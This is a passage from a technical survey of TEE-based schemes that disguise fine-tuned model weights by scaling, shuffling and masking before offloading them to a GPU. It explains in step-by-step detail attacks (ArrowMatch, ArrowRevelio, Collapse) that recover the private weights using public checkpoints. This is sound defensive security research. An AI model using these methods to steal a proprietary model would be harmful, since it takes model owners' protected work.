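At width 768, undoing the scaling takes only 768 divisions per token. Undoing the shuffle takes no arithmetic, but the TEE has to move every number in memory. Zhou and colleagues timed both on a 768-by-768 layer of BERT-base with an input of 768 tokens. The TEE took 0.87 milliseconds to undo the scaling and 4.12 milliseconds to undo the shuffle. Removing a rank-1 mask took 3.05 milliseconds, less than undoing the shuffle. The GPU took only 0.23 milliseconds to compute the matrix product.

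### How published schemes use them

The table shows how six schemes divide the model and its secrets.

| Scheme | The GPU holds | The TEE keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER (2022) | About 80% of the eligible operators, each multiplied by one secret number | The secret numbers and the other operators |
| ShadowNet (2023) | Reordered, scaled and masked filters, and some of the mask data | The order, the scales and the rest of the mask data |
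| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Matrices with shuffled rows or columns, in a different order for each block | The orders |
| CoreGuard (2024) | Shuffled matrices, with one order for all layers | The order |
| Tempo (2024) | Scaled and shuffled columns | The scales and the order |
| TSQP (2025) | The integer weights of a specially trained quantized model | The scaling factors |

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses a single secret number $\mu$ for each operator, meaning a layer or another step of the network. An operator is eligible for the GPU if multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero) all have this property. The GPU can run consecutive eligible operators without a break, and the TEE then divides the result once by the product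 of their secret numbers.

Data that crosses between the TEE and the GPU can reveal these numbers. Suppose the GPU runs a layer scaled by $\mu_1$ and returns $\mu_1 XW$. The TEE divides by $\mu_1$, applies ReLU and sends the result back to the GPU for the next layer. Wherever that result is positive, the adversary can divide $\mu_1 XW$ by it to recover $\mu_1$. SOTER therefore also scales the outputs of the TEE's operators by secret numbers. The GPU then receives $\mu_2\,\text{ReLU}(XW)$, and the adversary learns only the ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$.

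Shen and colleagues aim for semantic security, a cryptographic standard under which the disguised weights must reveal nothing significant about the originals. Multiplying all of an operator's weights by one number can't achieve this, because it preserves the ratios between them. In a matrix with 589,824 private weights, the only unknown left is that number. SOTER replaces the numbers from time to time, but each replacement only gives the adversary another multiple of the same matrix.

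In some networks, the adversary wouldn't need to find $\mu$. If a classifier consists of ReLUs, pooling and linear layers without bias terms, then a layer whose weights are $\mu$ times too large makes every class score $\mu$ times too large, so the highest score still belongs to the same class.

The operators that SOTER withholds from the GPU protect the model better than the scaling does, but they are slow to run. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a transformer took 760 milliseconds per input, including 440 milliseconds of computation in the TEE. They report that SOTER resisted model-stealing attacks about as well as running the whole model in the TEE. SOTER did far worse against Zhang and colleagues' later attack, which used public models.

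**ShadowNet.** This scheme protects convolutional image networks. It reorders and scales their filters, then adds a dense mask $F$. With the filters written as columns,

$$\widetilde{W} = WD\Pi + F, \qquad XW = (X\widetilde{W} - XF)\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1}.$$

Computing $XF$ in the TEE would cancel the saving, as with any dense mask, so ShadowNet has the GPU compute it. This keeps the TEE's work small, but the GPU then needs information about the mask. Zhou and colleagues point out that the adversary can use this information to attack the weights. Wang and colleagues consider such added masks easy to remove, which leaves the scaling and the shuffle to protect the weights.

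**TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard.** TransLinkGuard shuffles a transformer so that each block fits together internally but doesn't fit the next one. In block $i$, it shuffles the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the attention output matrix $W_o$. The input has to arrive in the matching order. For the query matrix $W_q$,

$$(X\Pi_i)(\Pi_i^{\top}W_q) = XW_q,$$

since the transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse. The GPU can go straight on to the attention products with this result. The shuffled output matrix $W_o\Pi_i$ then puts the attention output into the same order as the block's input. A transformer adds these two arrays together, and the GPU can do so without knowing the order.

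The next block needs its input in a different order, $\Pi_{i+1}$, so the TEE reorders the data between blocks. A thief who copied the GPU's memory and ran the blocks in sequence would give each block its input in the wrong order. TransLinkGuard also masks the traffic with a one-time pad. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) attacks precomputed variants of this kind of masking.

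CoreGuard uses one permutation for all layers, so data can leave each block in the order the next block needs, and the TEE doesn't have to rearrange it. But a single secret then protects every matrix. An adversary who works out the order from one layer knows it for all of them, and can combine evidence from many layers if one isn't enough.

**TSQP.** Many models on small devices are quantized, meaning they store each weight as a small integer and keep a scaling factor $s$ for each group of weights. The weights 0.031, −0.012 and 0.020 could become the integers 31, −12 and 20 with $s = 0.001$. TSQP puts the integers on the GPU and keeps the factors in the TEE, which multiplies the GPU's output by $s$. A quantized model needs this multiplication anyway, so the protection adds almost nothing to the running time. On a machine with Intel SGX, Wang and colleagues compared TSQP with Slalom, which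 sends the linear layers to the GPU without disguising their weights. TSQP took 1–2% longer than Slalom, while ShadowNet took 34–39% longer.

The integers still reveal the direction of each weight vector. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest becomes 127, as is usual with eight-bit integers, rounding turns a vector by less than 1°. TSQP therefore also adds a term to the training objective that penalises similarity to the public checkpoint, and the owner deploys the resulting "dissimilar" model. Training then takes more computation, and the owner has to limit the penalty to keep the model accurate.

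According to Wang and colleagues, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo were all evaluated by their designers with the weak test, in which the adversary fine-tunes the exposed weights without first undoing the disguise. In the later paper on LoRO, Xiong and colleagues, who include four of TSQP's five designers, report a statistical flaw in existing schemes of this kind and an attack that exploits it using prior knowledge of the model. Zhou and colleagues say the attack targets schemes based on shuffling, scaling and sparse masks, and that the prior knowledge is a public model.

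### What scaling and shuffling leave unchanged

The adversary can recover a secret order of 768 columns without searching the roughly $10^{1884}$ possible orders, because they can identify each column on its own.

Suppose that a column of the public checkpoint is $(3, 4)$ and that fine-tuning changes it to $(3.1, 3.9)$. The TEE multiplies it by 7 and moves it to an unknown position, where the adversary finds $(21.7, 27.3)$. Its cosine similarity to the public column is

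$$\frac{3 \times 21.7 + 4 \times 27.3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}\,\sqrt{21.7^2 + 27.3^2}} = \frac{174.3}{5 \times 34.87} \approx 0.9996.$$

The factor of 7 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If another public column is $(4, -3)$, its similarity to the exposed column is only about 0.03. The adversary therefore knows which public column the exposed one came from, and so its original position. A negative scaling factor would make the similarity −0.9996, but an adversary who ignores the sign would still find the match.

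The public column also gives a good estimate of the private column's length. The public column has length 5 and the exposed column has length 34.87, so the adversary multiplies the exposed column by $5/34.87$ and gets $(3.111, 3.914)$. This result is almost eight times closer to the private column $(3.1, 3.9)$ than the public column is. Its direction is exactly right, and its length is wrong by only 0.4%. The adversary therefore recovers most of what fine-tuning changed without learning that the secret number was 7.

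Accidental matches would be common if each column had only two numbers, but they are very unlikely with 768, given the gap between 2° and 78° that Wang and colleagues measured.

Shuffling the rows instead doesn't prevent the attack. It rearranges the entries inside each column, so the columns no longer match the public ones, but it only moves the rows, so the adversary can compare those instead. Against TransLinkGuard, the adversary matches rows in the query, key and value matrices and columns in the attention output matrix.

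### ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack called ArrowMatch, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The 2024 paper on GroupCover, a scheme that mixes weight vectors with one another, had already attacked lightweight obfuscation. ArrowMatch works on one weight matrix at a time and then on the assembled model:

1. The adversary compares each exposed column $\widetilde{w}_i$ with every column of the public matrix and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity. Its index is the estimated original position, $\sigma(i) = \arg\max_j \cos(\widetilde{w}_i, w_{\text{pre},j})$.
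2. The adversary moves the exposed column to that position and gives it the length of the public column:

$$w_{\text{init},\sigma(i)} = \frac{\|w_{\text{pre},\sigma(i)}\|}{\|\widetilde{w}_i\|}\,\widetilde{w}_i.$$

3. After doing this for every layer, the adversary fine-tunes the restored model on a small set of examples labelled by the victim. This corrects the remaining errors in the lengths.

The matching takes little computation. Comparing all 768 exposed columns with all 768 public ones requires about as much arithmetic as running 768 tokens through the layer, which took 0.23 milliseconds on the GPU in Zhou and colleagues' test. The adversary spends nearly all of its computing time on the fine-tuning.

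Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four models. ViT-Base classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food101 (photographs of 101 kinds of food). BERT-base and GPT-2 each did four language tasks: MNLI, SST-2, QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, did only SST-2. The adversary had labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the training set. For CIFAR-100, that is fewer than 500 images, or about five per class.

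The five defences were SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and TSQP. Wang and colleagues left out CoreGuard and KV-Shield, another 2024 scheme, because both disguise the weights the same way TransLinkGuard does. The table averages the results over the twelve combinations of model and task.

| Defence | Accuracy when the adversary loads the exposed weights unchanged | Accuracy with ArrowMatch | Share of the black-box to white-box gap that ArrowMatch closes |
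|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | 39.5% | 89.1% | 97% |
| Tempo | 35.5% | 89.0% | 97% |
| ShadowNet | 38.1% | 88.9% | 97% |
| SOTER | 35.7% | 88.3% | 95% |
| TSQP | 35.8% | 87.4% | 92% |

The white-box average was 90.1% and the black-box average 55.5%. All five defences passed their designers' favoured test, in which the adversary uses the exposed weights as they are, but they gave little protection once the adversary compared the directions of the weight vectors.

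Wang and colleagues also checked the recovered positions and lengths separately. ArrowMatch put every column of BERT-base and GPT-2 back in its original position and misplaced one or two in 10,000 for ViT-Base. After fine-tuning, the recovered lengths differed from the true ones by less than 0.3% on average for BERT-base and GPT-2 and by 1.2% to 1.8% for ViT-Base.

The thefts were less complete on images, perhaps partly because the errors in the lengths were larger. On Food101, the surrogates scored between 81.8% and 85.6%, while the white-box adversary scored 91.5%. If success means scoring within five percentage points of the white-box adversary, the attack failed in seven of the 60 combinations of defence, model and task. Five of those were on Food101, and the other two involved TSQP. Even in these cases, the surrogates were far better than black-box ones, which scored 36.3% on Food101.

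SOTER has a small advantage over the other schemes because it keeps 20% of the weights in the TEE. TSQP's advantage probably comes from its special training, since scaling alone doesn't protect against an attack that compares the directions of weight vectors. Part of TSQP's advantage could also come from the model it protects, which is trained differently and may be less accurate than the ordinary one.

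The attack is also practical. Wang and colleagues published their code and estimate that, on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards, fine-tuning the BERT-base victims takes about 7.5 hours and attacking them takes 1.7 hours. For GPT2-XL, they estimate 12 hours for fine-tuning and one hour for the attack.

Newer models are no safer. Zhou and colleagues attacked the weight transformations of TSQP and TransLinkGuard on BERT-base, ViT-Base and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a language model from 2024. Their attack, Collapse, finds the original column order by comparing directions, as ArrowMatch does, and also handles masks. Over ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates averaged 90.5% against TSQP and 90.6% against TransLinkGuard, close to the white-box average of 91.1%. Each average uses a single run per combination, but the gap between the baselines is too wide for chance to explain the result.

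### When comparing directions should fail

ArrowMatch needs a public vector to compare with each private one, and there is none if the owner trained the model from scratch. Wang and colleagues accept that simple scaling and shuffling may be enough in that case, but they did not test this. An attacker might still find the secrets in other ways, such as from unmasked traffic, a problem that Shen and colleagues had to fix in SOTER.

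In a fine-tuned model, the final classifier for the new task is usually the only layer without a public counterpart, and the adversary can train a replacement for it, as with DarkneTZ.

A model with a public ancestor could also be hard to match if its weights had moved very far from the ancestor's. A column becomes hard to match only when its similarity to its own public column drops to that of the next closest public column, which averaged 0.2. For a change in a random direction, this means adding a vector about five times as long as the original. The fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues measured added about 3.5% of the original length, so the change would have to be roughly 140 times larger.

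None of the victim models in the tests came close. BERT-base moved furthest, by an average of about 3°. The results therefore cover ordinary fine-tuning well, but they don't show what would happen after long further training on a very large private dataset. The adversary also had the correct checkpoint in every test. The attack would be harder if the owner could hide which public model they started from, although existing fingerprinting methods can often identify it.

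TSQP comes closest to testing the effect of deliberately moving weights away from the checkpoint, because its training does this. Wang and colleagues searched for the most effective penalty settings that didn't reduce accuracy too much, but ArrowMatch still closed 92% of the gap.

LoRA, the low-rank form of fine-tuning, gives the owner no more protection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA at rank 16, disguised the resulting weights and repeated the attack. On SST-2, all the surrogates scored within about one percentage point of the white-box adversary. On CIFAR-100, they scored between 82.0% and 85.3%, compared with 92.7% for the white-box adversary and 47.2% for the black-box one.

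To stop the comparison without retraining the model, a defender must change the vectors' directions. Scaling and reordering whole vectors does not do this, so each exposed column must also contain something besides its original. The TEE then has to either compute a correction from the input $X$ or separate the columns it has mixed together. ArrowCloak, the defence Wang and colleagues propose, adds a multiple of one secret vector to every column, and surrogates built with ArrowMatch then averaged only 60.0%. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on GroupCover, which also changes directions, because they thought it required too much computation in the TEE for a lightweight scheme.

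## Adding a low-rank mask to the weights

A low-rank mask changes the directions of all the weight vectors with little work for the TEE, because it is built from only a few secret vectors. Two schemes from 2025, LoRO and ArrowCloak, use such masks, and both withstood the attacks their designers tried. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in seconds with an attack called ArrowRevelio, which needs only the exposed weights and the public checkpoint. Because the mask uses so few vectors, it leaves a pattern across the whole matrix that the adversary can find and remove.

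### Turning every column with a few secret vectors

In the simplest case, the mask has rank 1. The TEE picks one secret vector $a$ and a secret number $b_j$ for each column, and adds $b_j a$ to column $j$. If the added part is perpendicular to the column $w_j$ and $m$ times as long, the cosine between the exposed column and the original is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}.$$

At $m = 5$ the cosine is about 0.2, an angle of 79°, which should be enough to defeat ArrowMatch.

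To correct the output for a token $x$, the TEE computes the single number $x \cdot a$, multiplies it by each $b_j$ and subtracts the results. At width 768, this takes 1,536 multiplications. A sparse mask over 1% of the matrix takes almost four times as many and changes the directions of the columns much less.

A mask of rank $r$ uses $r$ secret vectors, the columns of a thin matrix $A$, and adds a different mixture of them to each weight vector:

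$$\widetilde{W} = W + AB^{\top}, \qquad X\widetilde{W} - (XA)B^{\top} = XW.$$

Zhou and colleagues found that masking a BERT-base layer takes about one millisecond at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The TEE does this only when it sets new keys. Removing the mask takes longer, and the TEE has to do it for every input.

### LoRO

LoRO, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, came out of an attack on older schemes. Xiong calls it Model Stealing attack with Prior, and it treats each kind of disguise separately:

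- For a shuffle, the adversary measures how similar the disguised data are to their public counterparts and finds the best one-to-one matching.
- For secret scaling, the adversary compares the variance of the disguised weights with the variance of the public weights, which gives an estimate of the factor.
- For a mask on scattered weights, the adversary uses gradients from a small dataset to locate the abnormal entries and retrains only those.

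The adversary then fine-tunes the whole repaired model on a small dataset. A dense mask should defeat all of these steps, because it changes every entry and hides the distribution of the original weights. But the arithmetic that dense masks require slows inference. The masks for a model with seven billion weights could also fill several gigabytes, and moving them in and out of the TEE's small protected memory slows inference further.

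LoRO builds its dense masks from low-rank factors, which reduces the arithmetic. It also reuses a few of these factors in all layers, and Xiong reports that this reuse cuts the protected memory from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. The scheme needs no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy. Its 1.49-fold latency is an average from experiments on both Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone.

The surrogates built against LoRO had 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes. A ratio below 1 means the adversary would have done better to ignore the masked weights. The result is therefore more informative about this attack than about the defence, and a better attack could still exist.

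One candidate is simple. If the mask is the only disguise, the adversary can subtract the public checkpoint:

$$\widetilde{W} - W_{\text{pre}} = AB^{\top} + (W - W_{\text{pre}}).$$

The adversary knows everything on the left. On the right, the fine-tuning change is only about 3.5% as large as the weights, while the mask must be several times larger than the weights to hide their directions. So nearly all of the difference is the mask, which lies in just $r$ directions that standard linear algebra can find. The attack Xiong describes doesn't include this step. Reusing factors across layers probably helps the adversary further, since an adversary who has estimated a factor in one layer can look for it in the next.

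### ArrowCloak

ArrowCloak, the defence from Wang and colleagues, combines a rank-1 mask with scaling and shuffling. The adversary can't subtract the checkpoint directly, because they don't know which public column belongs to which exposed one, or at what scale. For each weight matrix, the TEE or the owner's server does the following:

1. It draws a secret number $k_j$ for each column and adds up the columns in those proportions. The result is the shared mask vector $v = Wk = \sum_j k_j w_j$.
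2. It draws a scale $p_i$ and a mask coefficient $q_i$ for each column, and replaces the column $w_i$ with $p_i w_i + q_i v$.
3. It shuffles the columns with a secret permutation $\Pi$.

With the scales on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and the coefficients in a vector $q$, the GPU receives

$$\widetilde{W} = (WD + vq^{\top})\,\Pi,$$

and the TEE recovers the output with

$$XW = (X\widetilde{W})\,\Pi^{-1}D^{-1} - (Xv)\,q^{\top}D^{-1}.$$

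The only new work compared with scaling and shuffling is the product $Xv$, which is one number per token, and its multiples.

For example, let the private columns be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and let $k = (1,2,3)$. Then $v = (1,2,3)$ as well.

| Private column | Scale $p$ | Coefficient $q$ | Exposed column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 5 | (7, 10, 15) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | (2, 7, 6) |
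| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 | (4, 8, 14) |

For the token $(2,1,1)$, the GPU returns 39, 17 and 30 in shuffled order. The TEE restores the order and computes $x \cdot v = 7$. It then gets $(39 - 5 \times 7)/2 = 2$, $(17 - 2 \times 7)/3 = 1$ and $(30 - 4 \times 7)/2 = 1$, which is the correct output.

The exposed column $(7,10,15)$ came from $(1,0,0)$, but its cosine similarity to $(1,0,0)$ is only 0.36. Its similarity is 0.52 to $(0,1,0)$ and 0.78 to $(0,0,1)$, so ArrowMatch would assign it to the wrong place.

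The same thing happened to real models. ArrowMatch surrogates averaged 60.0% against ArrowCloak, closing only about 13% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines. For BERT-base on the sentiment task SST-2, the surrogate scored 73.5%, halfway between the two baselines, but in three other cases surrogates scored below the black-box baseline. For victims fine-tuned with LoRA, surrogates averaged 1.01 times the black-box accuracy.

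On a machine with Intel SGX, ArrowCloak took 42% to 50% longer than Slalom, and running the whole model in the TEE took 2.4 to 3.6 times as long as ArrowCloak. The correction inside the TEE accounted for 41% of ArrowCloak's running time.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the mask turned the columns. By all three of their measures, the distance between an exposed column and its public counterpart was about 91% of the distance between unrelated vectors. The figure is probably below 100% because about one column in eleven received a mask coefficient of zero and kept its original direction, as would happen if the coefficients were drawn evenly from the whole numbers 0 to 10.

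A larger problem was that Wang and colleagues tested the scheme only against ArrowMatch, the method it was built to stop. An adversary who knows that all the masks point along one vector would look for that vector first. The researchers' other support for the scheme was an argument from Learning with Errors, a hard problem in cryptography.

### ArrowRevelio, step by step

Liu and colleagues use the same threat model as Wang and colleagues, except that their adversary sends no queries to the victim and has no labelled data. The attack handles each matrix separately:

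1. The adversary computes the average of all exposed columns and subtracts it from each of them. After this centring, only the differences between columns are left.
2. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and gives each direction a strength, its singular value. The strongest direction $\hat{u}$ is the estimate of the mask vector's direction.
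3. They project $\hat{u}$ out of every exposed and every public column, which means removing the part of each column that lies along $\hat{u}$. If the estimate is good, the mask disappears from the exposed columns.
4. They compute the cosine similarity between every projected public column and every projected exposed column. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, which reveals the secret order.
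5. For each matched pair, they fit a scale $\hat{p}_i$ and a mask amount $\hat{b}_i$ by least squares, so that $\hat{p}_i w_{\text{pre},i} + \hat{b}_i \hat{u}$ comes as close as possible to the exposed column $\widetilde{w}_i$ (numbered here by its recovered position).
6. They undo both changes to the exposed column: $\hat{w}_i = (\widetilde{w}_i - \hat{b}_i\hat{u})/\hat{p}_i$.

In the three-column example, suppose that the adversary has found the direction of $v = (1,2,3)$. The exposed column $(7,10,15)$ has inner product 72 with $v$, and $v$ has inner product 14 with itself. Projecting $v$ out gives

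$$(7,10,15) - \tfrac{72}{14}(1,2,3) \approx (1.857, -0.286, -0.429).$$

The same operation on the public column $(1,0,0)$ gives $(0.929, -0.143, -0.214)$, which is exactly half as long and points the same way, so the cosine similarity is 1. For the other two public columns it is −0.18 and −0.37, so the match is clear. The fit then returns a scale of 2 and five times $v$, and the last step gives back $(1,0,0)$.

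In this example, the victim's columns equal the public ones. With a fine-tuned model, the fit is slightly off, but the adversary still recovers most of the private fine-tuning, because step 6 starts from the exposed column and uses the public column only to estimate two numbers. Along $\hat{u}$, the adversary can't separate the fine-tuning from the mask, so the reconstruction takes the public value there. For a column with 768 entries, the adversary loses one dimension of the fine-tuning and recovers the other 767, apart from a small error in the scale.

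### Why the mask direction stands out

The attack depends on step 2, and a rough count shows why that step works so well. Suppose a matrix has 768 private columns of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular to one another. ArrowCloak's released code draws each $k_j$ from the whole numbers 0 to 4, whose squares average 6, so $v$ has a squared length of about $6 \times 768 = 4{,}608$. The mask coefficients have a variance of about 10. After centring, the squared lengths of the masks therefore add up to around

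$$768 \times 10 \times 4{,}608 \approx 35 \text{ million},$$

all of it along one line. The private columns would add up to only 3,072 even if the scaling doubled every length, and this total is spread over hundreds of directions. The strongest direction in the matrix is then almost exactly the direction of $v$.

Drawing larger coefficients would make the mask easier to find. Giving every column the same coefficient wouldn't help either, because subtracting the average column in step 1 would remove the mask.

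The advantage also grows with the width $n$ of the model. The mask's total grows with $n^2$, since there are more columns and $v$ is a sum of more columns, while the private total grows with $n$. Liu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $\lambda = \|\tilde{q}\|^2\|v\|^2$ be the strength of the mask, where $\tilde{q}$ holds the coefficients after centring, and let $\delta$ be the strength of everything else. The angle $\theta$ between the estimated and the true mask direction then satisfies

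$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda}.$$

The ratio $\delta/\lambda$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the private columns don't largely cancel out when added to form $v$ and their average length doesn't grow with the width. Liu and colleagues found neither severe cancellation nor growth in average length in the protected matrices of ViT-B/16, BERT-base and GPT-2. The ratio was below 0.0006 in every layer. At that ratio, the guarantee allows an error of about 2°, but the measured error never exceeded 0.032°.

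An error that small hardly affects the matching. If the projection barely shortens the columns, it changes each similarity by at most about 0.002, while a correct pair's similarity is typically 0.8 higher than the next-best pair's. The attack would be less reliable on a small matrix. For the three exposed columns in the example, the strongest direction after centring is 19° away from $v$.

The owner could try to hide the mask by making it weaker. In a square matrix whose columns behave like random vectors of length 1, the largest singular value is about 2. A rank-1 mask that stays below this level adds at most $2/\sqrt{768} \approx 7\%$ to a typical column's length and turns it by 4°, far too little to stop ArrowMatch. Spreading the mask over 192 equally weak directions would turn the columns by 45°, which still leaves a similarity of 0.7 to the correct public column. Trained matrices already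 have some strong directions, so the true limits are looser, but a mask large enough to disguise the columns' directions is still hard to hide.

### How much of the victim the attack recovered

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task, using the coefficient distributions from ArrowCloak's released code and fresh secrets for every layer. Kvasir-SEG is a dataset of medical images in which the model must outline polyps. The last two target models are versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that others had adapted with LoRA to draw jewelry and emoji.

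| Model and task | Order recovered | Victim's score | Surrogate's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, jewelry | 100% | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, emoji | 100% | – | – | – |

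The scores are accuracy for the three classifiers and, for Kvasir-SEG, the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ArrowMatch surrogates had scored 55.2%, 73.5% and 52.9% against ArrowCloak on the three classification tasks, even though ArrowMatch used labelled examples. Each team trained its own victim models, but the two sets were about equally accurate, so the comparison is fair.

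The BERT-base surrogate disagreed with its victim on only about one input in 200.

The copies of the diffusion models were less faithful. Liu and colleagues gave victim and surrogate the same prompts and random seeds and compared the resulting images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio was 18.5 decibels for jewelry and 14.4 for emoji, or typical pixel errors of 12% and 19% of the full brightness range. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.61 for jewelry and 0.85 for emoji. The emoji images showed the same main subject but differed in accessories, backgrounds and exact outlines. Since the attack recovered the order of the columns perfectly in both models, the differences must come from small errors in the reconstructed weights, which can build up over the many steps a diffusion model takes to refine an image. A thief who wants a generator with the same style may not mind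 these differences, but the tests only measure how close the surrogate's images are to the victim's, not how good they are.

The attack took 11.5 seconds for BERT-base on a machine with a 16-core processor and one NVIDIA RTX 6000 graphics card. Its running time grows with the cube of the matrix width, so a matrix of width 4,096, common in models with seven billion weights, would take roughly 150 times as long as one of width 768. Each matrix would probably still take less than a minute, so the size of current models offers no protection.

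The claim that the attack needs no labelled data probably has one exception. ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 each have 48 protected matrices, the same number as in their transformer blocks, so the small final classifier was presumably not among them. If the owner kept that classifier in the TEE, the adversary would need some labelled examples to replace it, as with DarkneTZ.

### Raising the rank

Since one mask direction is easy to remove, an owner might use many. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with SST-2, extending ArrowCloak to $r$ mask directions and adapting the attack to project out all $r$.

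An adversary who doesn't know $r$ can find it by listing the singular values from largest to smallest and looking for the sharpest drop between neighbours. With a mask of rank 64, the 65th value is at least 306 times smaller than the 64th. At rank 512, the drop is still at least 95-fold. This method found the correct rank in all 72 matrices at every rank Liu and colleagues tried, from 2 to 512.

A higher rank requires more arithmetic in the TEE. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, each mask direction takes $d + m$ multiplications per token, while the layer takes $d \times m$. Each of BERT-base's 12 blocks has four matrices of 768 by 768 and two feed-forward matrices with sides of 768 and 3,072, so a mask of rank $r$ requires $r/512$ of the arithmetic that running the layers in the TEE would take.

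| Matrices | Number | Multiplications per mask direction | Multiplications for the layers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 by 768 | 48 | 48 × 1,536 = 73,728 | 48 × 589,824 = 28,311,552 |
| Feed-forward | 24 | 24 × 3,840 = 92,160 | 24 × 2,359,296 = 56,623,104 |
| Total | 72 | 165,888 | 84,934,656 |

The second total is exactly 512 times the first. The next table sets the cost of the mask against the success of the attack.

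| Mask rank | Order recovered | Agreement with the victim | TEE arithmetic, compared with running the layers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

SST-2 has only two classes, so an agreement of 48.05% is no better than chance. A rank-512 mask therefore stops this attack, but at that rank the saving is gone. At half that rank, the surrogate still matches the victim's answer three times out of four. The adversary in these tests had no labelled data. One who fine-tuned the recovered model on a few thousand labelled examples could probably do better, so the agreement figures are a lower bound on how much the exposed weights reveal.

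Even at rank 512, the adversary recovers the secret order almost without error. The projection removes 512 of the 768 dimensions, but the remaining 256 are enough to tell the columns apart. The adversary recovers the weights themselves less accurately. Within the mask's directions, it can't separate the private change from the mask and has to use public values instead. A rank-512 mask therefore hides the fine-tuning in two-thirds of the dimensions, while a rank-64 mask hides it in only a twelfth.

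If the owner has to hide a fixed fraction of the dimensions, widening the model doesn't reduce the TEE's share of the arithmetic. For a model with BERT-base's proportions and width $n$, that share is $1.5\,r/n$, so hiding two-thirds of the dimensions leaves no saving at any width.

### An adversary with the wrong checkpoint

Both the matching and the fit need the public model that the victim was derived from. Liu and colleagues tested this by attacking a GPT-2 victim with two candidate checkpoints, the correct one and another model of the same architecture that someone else had trained from scratch.

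| Reference model | Selection score | Order recovered | Surrogate's accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own checkpoint | 0.805 | 100% | 91.06% |
| Independently trained GPT-2 | 0.009 | 0.09% | 51.83% |

With the wrong reference, the adversary put 0.09% of the columns in the right place, about the same as guessing, and the surrogate was useless. Two networks trained separately can do the same job with entirely different weight vectors, so the adversary had nothing to match. The mask didn't help in either case, because the adversary can find and remove it without any public model.

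The selection score is the average gap, over all exposed columns, between the best similarity and the second-best. Computing it requires only the exposed weights and a candidate checkpoint, so an adversary unsure which model the owner started from can download several with the right layer sizes and keep the one with the highest score. Scores of 0.805 and 0.009 are so far apart that the adversary is unlikely to choose the wrong one. An owner who fine-tuned a public model therefore gains almost nothing by hiding its name, unless the adversary can't obtain that model. The experiment doesn't cover intermediate cases, such as a reference that is a sibling of the true checkpoint.

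## Combining transformations and refreshing the keys

ArrowCloak adds a low-rank mask to scaling and shuffling, but one attack removed all three. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed why it doesn't work well to stack more disguises, or to change the secret keys so often that the adversary has little time with any one version of the weights. Every efficient combination of sparse masks, low-rank masks, scaling and shuffling reduces to a single formula. Their attack, Collapse, compares versions of the weights disguised with that formula under different keys, and recovers a working copy of the model.

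### What stacking guarantees

If the TEE applies two transformations to the weights in sequence, it can recover the layer's exact output by undoing the second and then the first. The TEE's total work is the sum of the work for each transformation. For a 768-by-768 layer of BERT-base, the recovery times that Zhou and colleagues measured for a sparse mask, a rank-2 mask, a scaling and a shuffle add up to about 18 milliseconds.

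Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under one condition, a combination of transformations is no easier to break than any of its parts. For example, an adversary with a program that breaks shuffling and scaling together could also break shuffling alone, by multiplying the columns of the shuffled matrix by random numbers and running the program on the result.

The condition is that the adversary can imitate everything the GPU would see under the full combination. Zhou and colleagues assume this without checking it for each scheme, but such imitation isn't always easy. For example, to imitate a fixed sparse mask on top of a shuffle whose order keeps changing, the adversary would have to alter the same private columns each time, which requires knowing where the shuffle had put them.

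Even when the condition holds, a stack is guaranteed only to be at least as hard to break as its strongest part.

### One formula for every combination

Let $S$ be a sparse mask, $L$ a low-rank mask, $D$ a scaling and $\Pi$ a shuffle. Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient sequence of these operations, in any order and with any repetitions, gives the GPU a matrix of the form

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

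The proof uses seven rules for rewriting one sequence as another. In the table, $M$ stands for either a scaling or a shuffle.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| $D_1D_2 = D_{12}$ | Two scalings in a row are one scaling |
| $\Pi_1\Pi_2 = \Pi_{12}$ | Two shuffles in a row are one shuffle |
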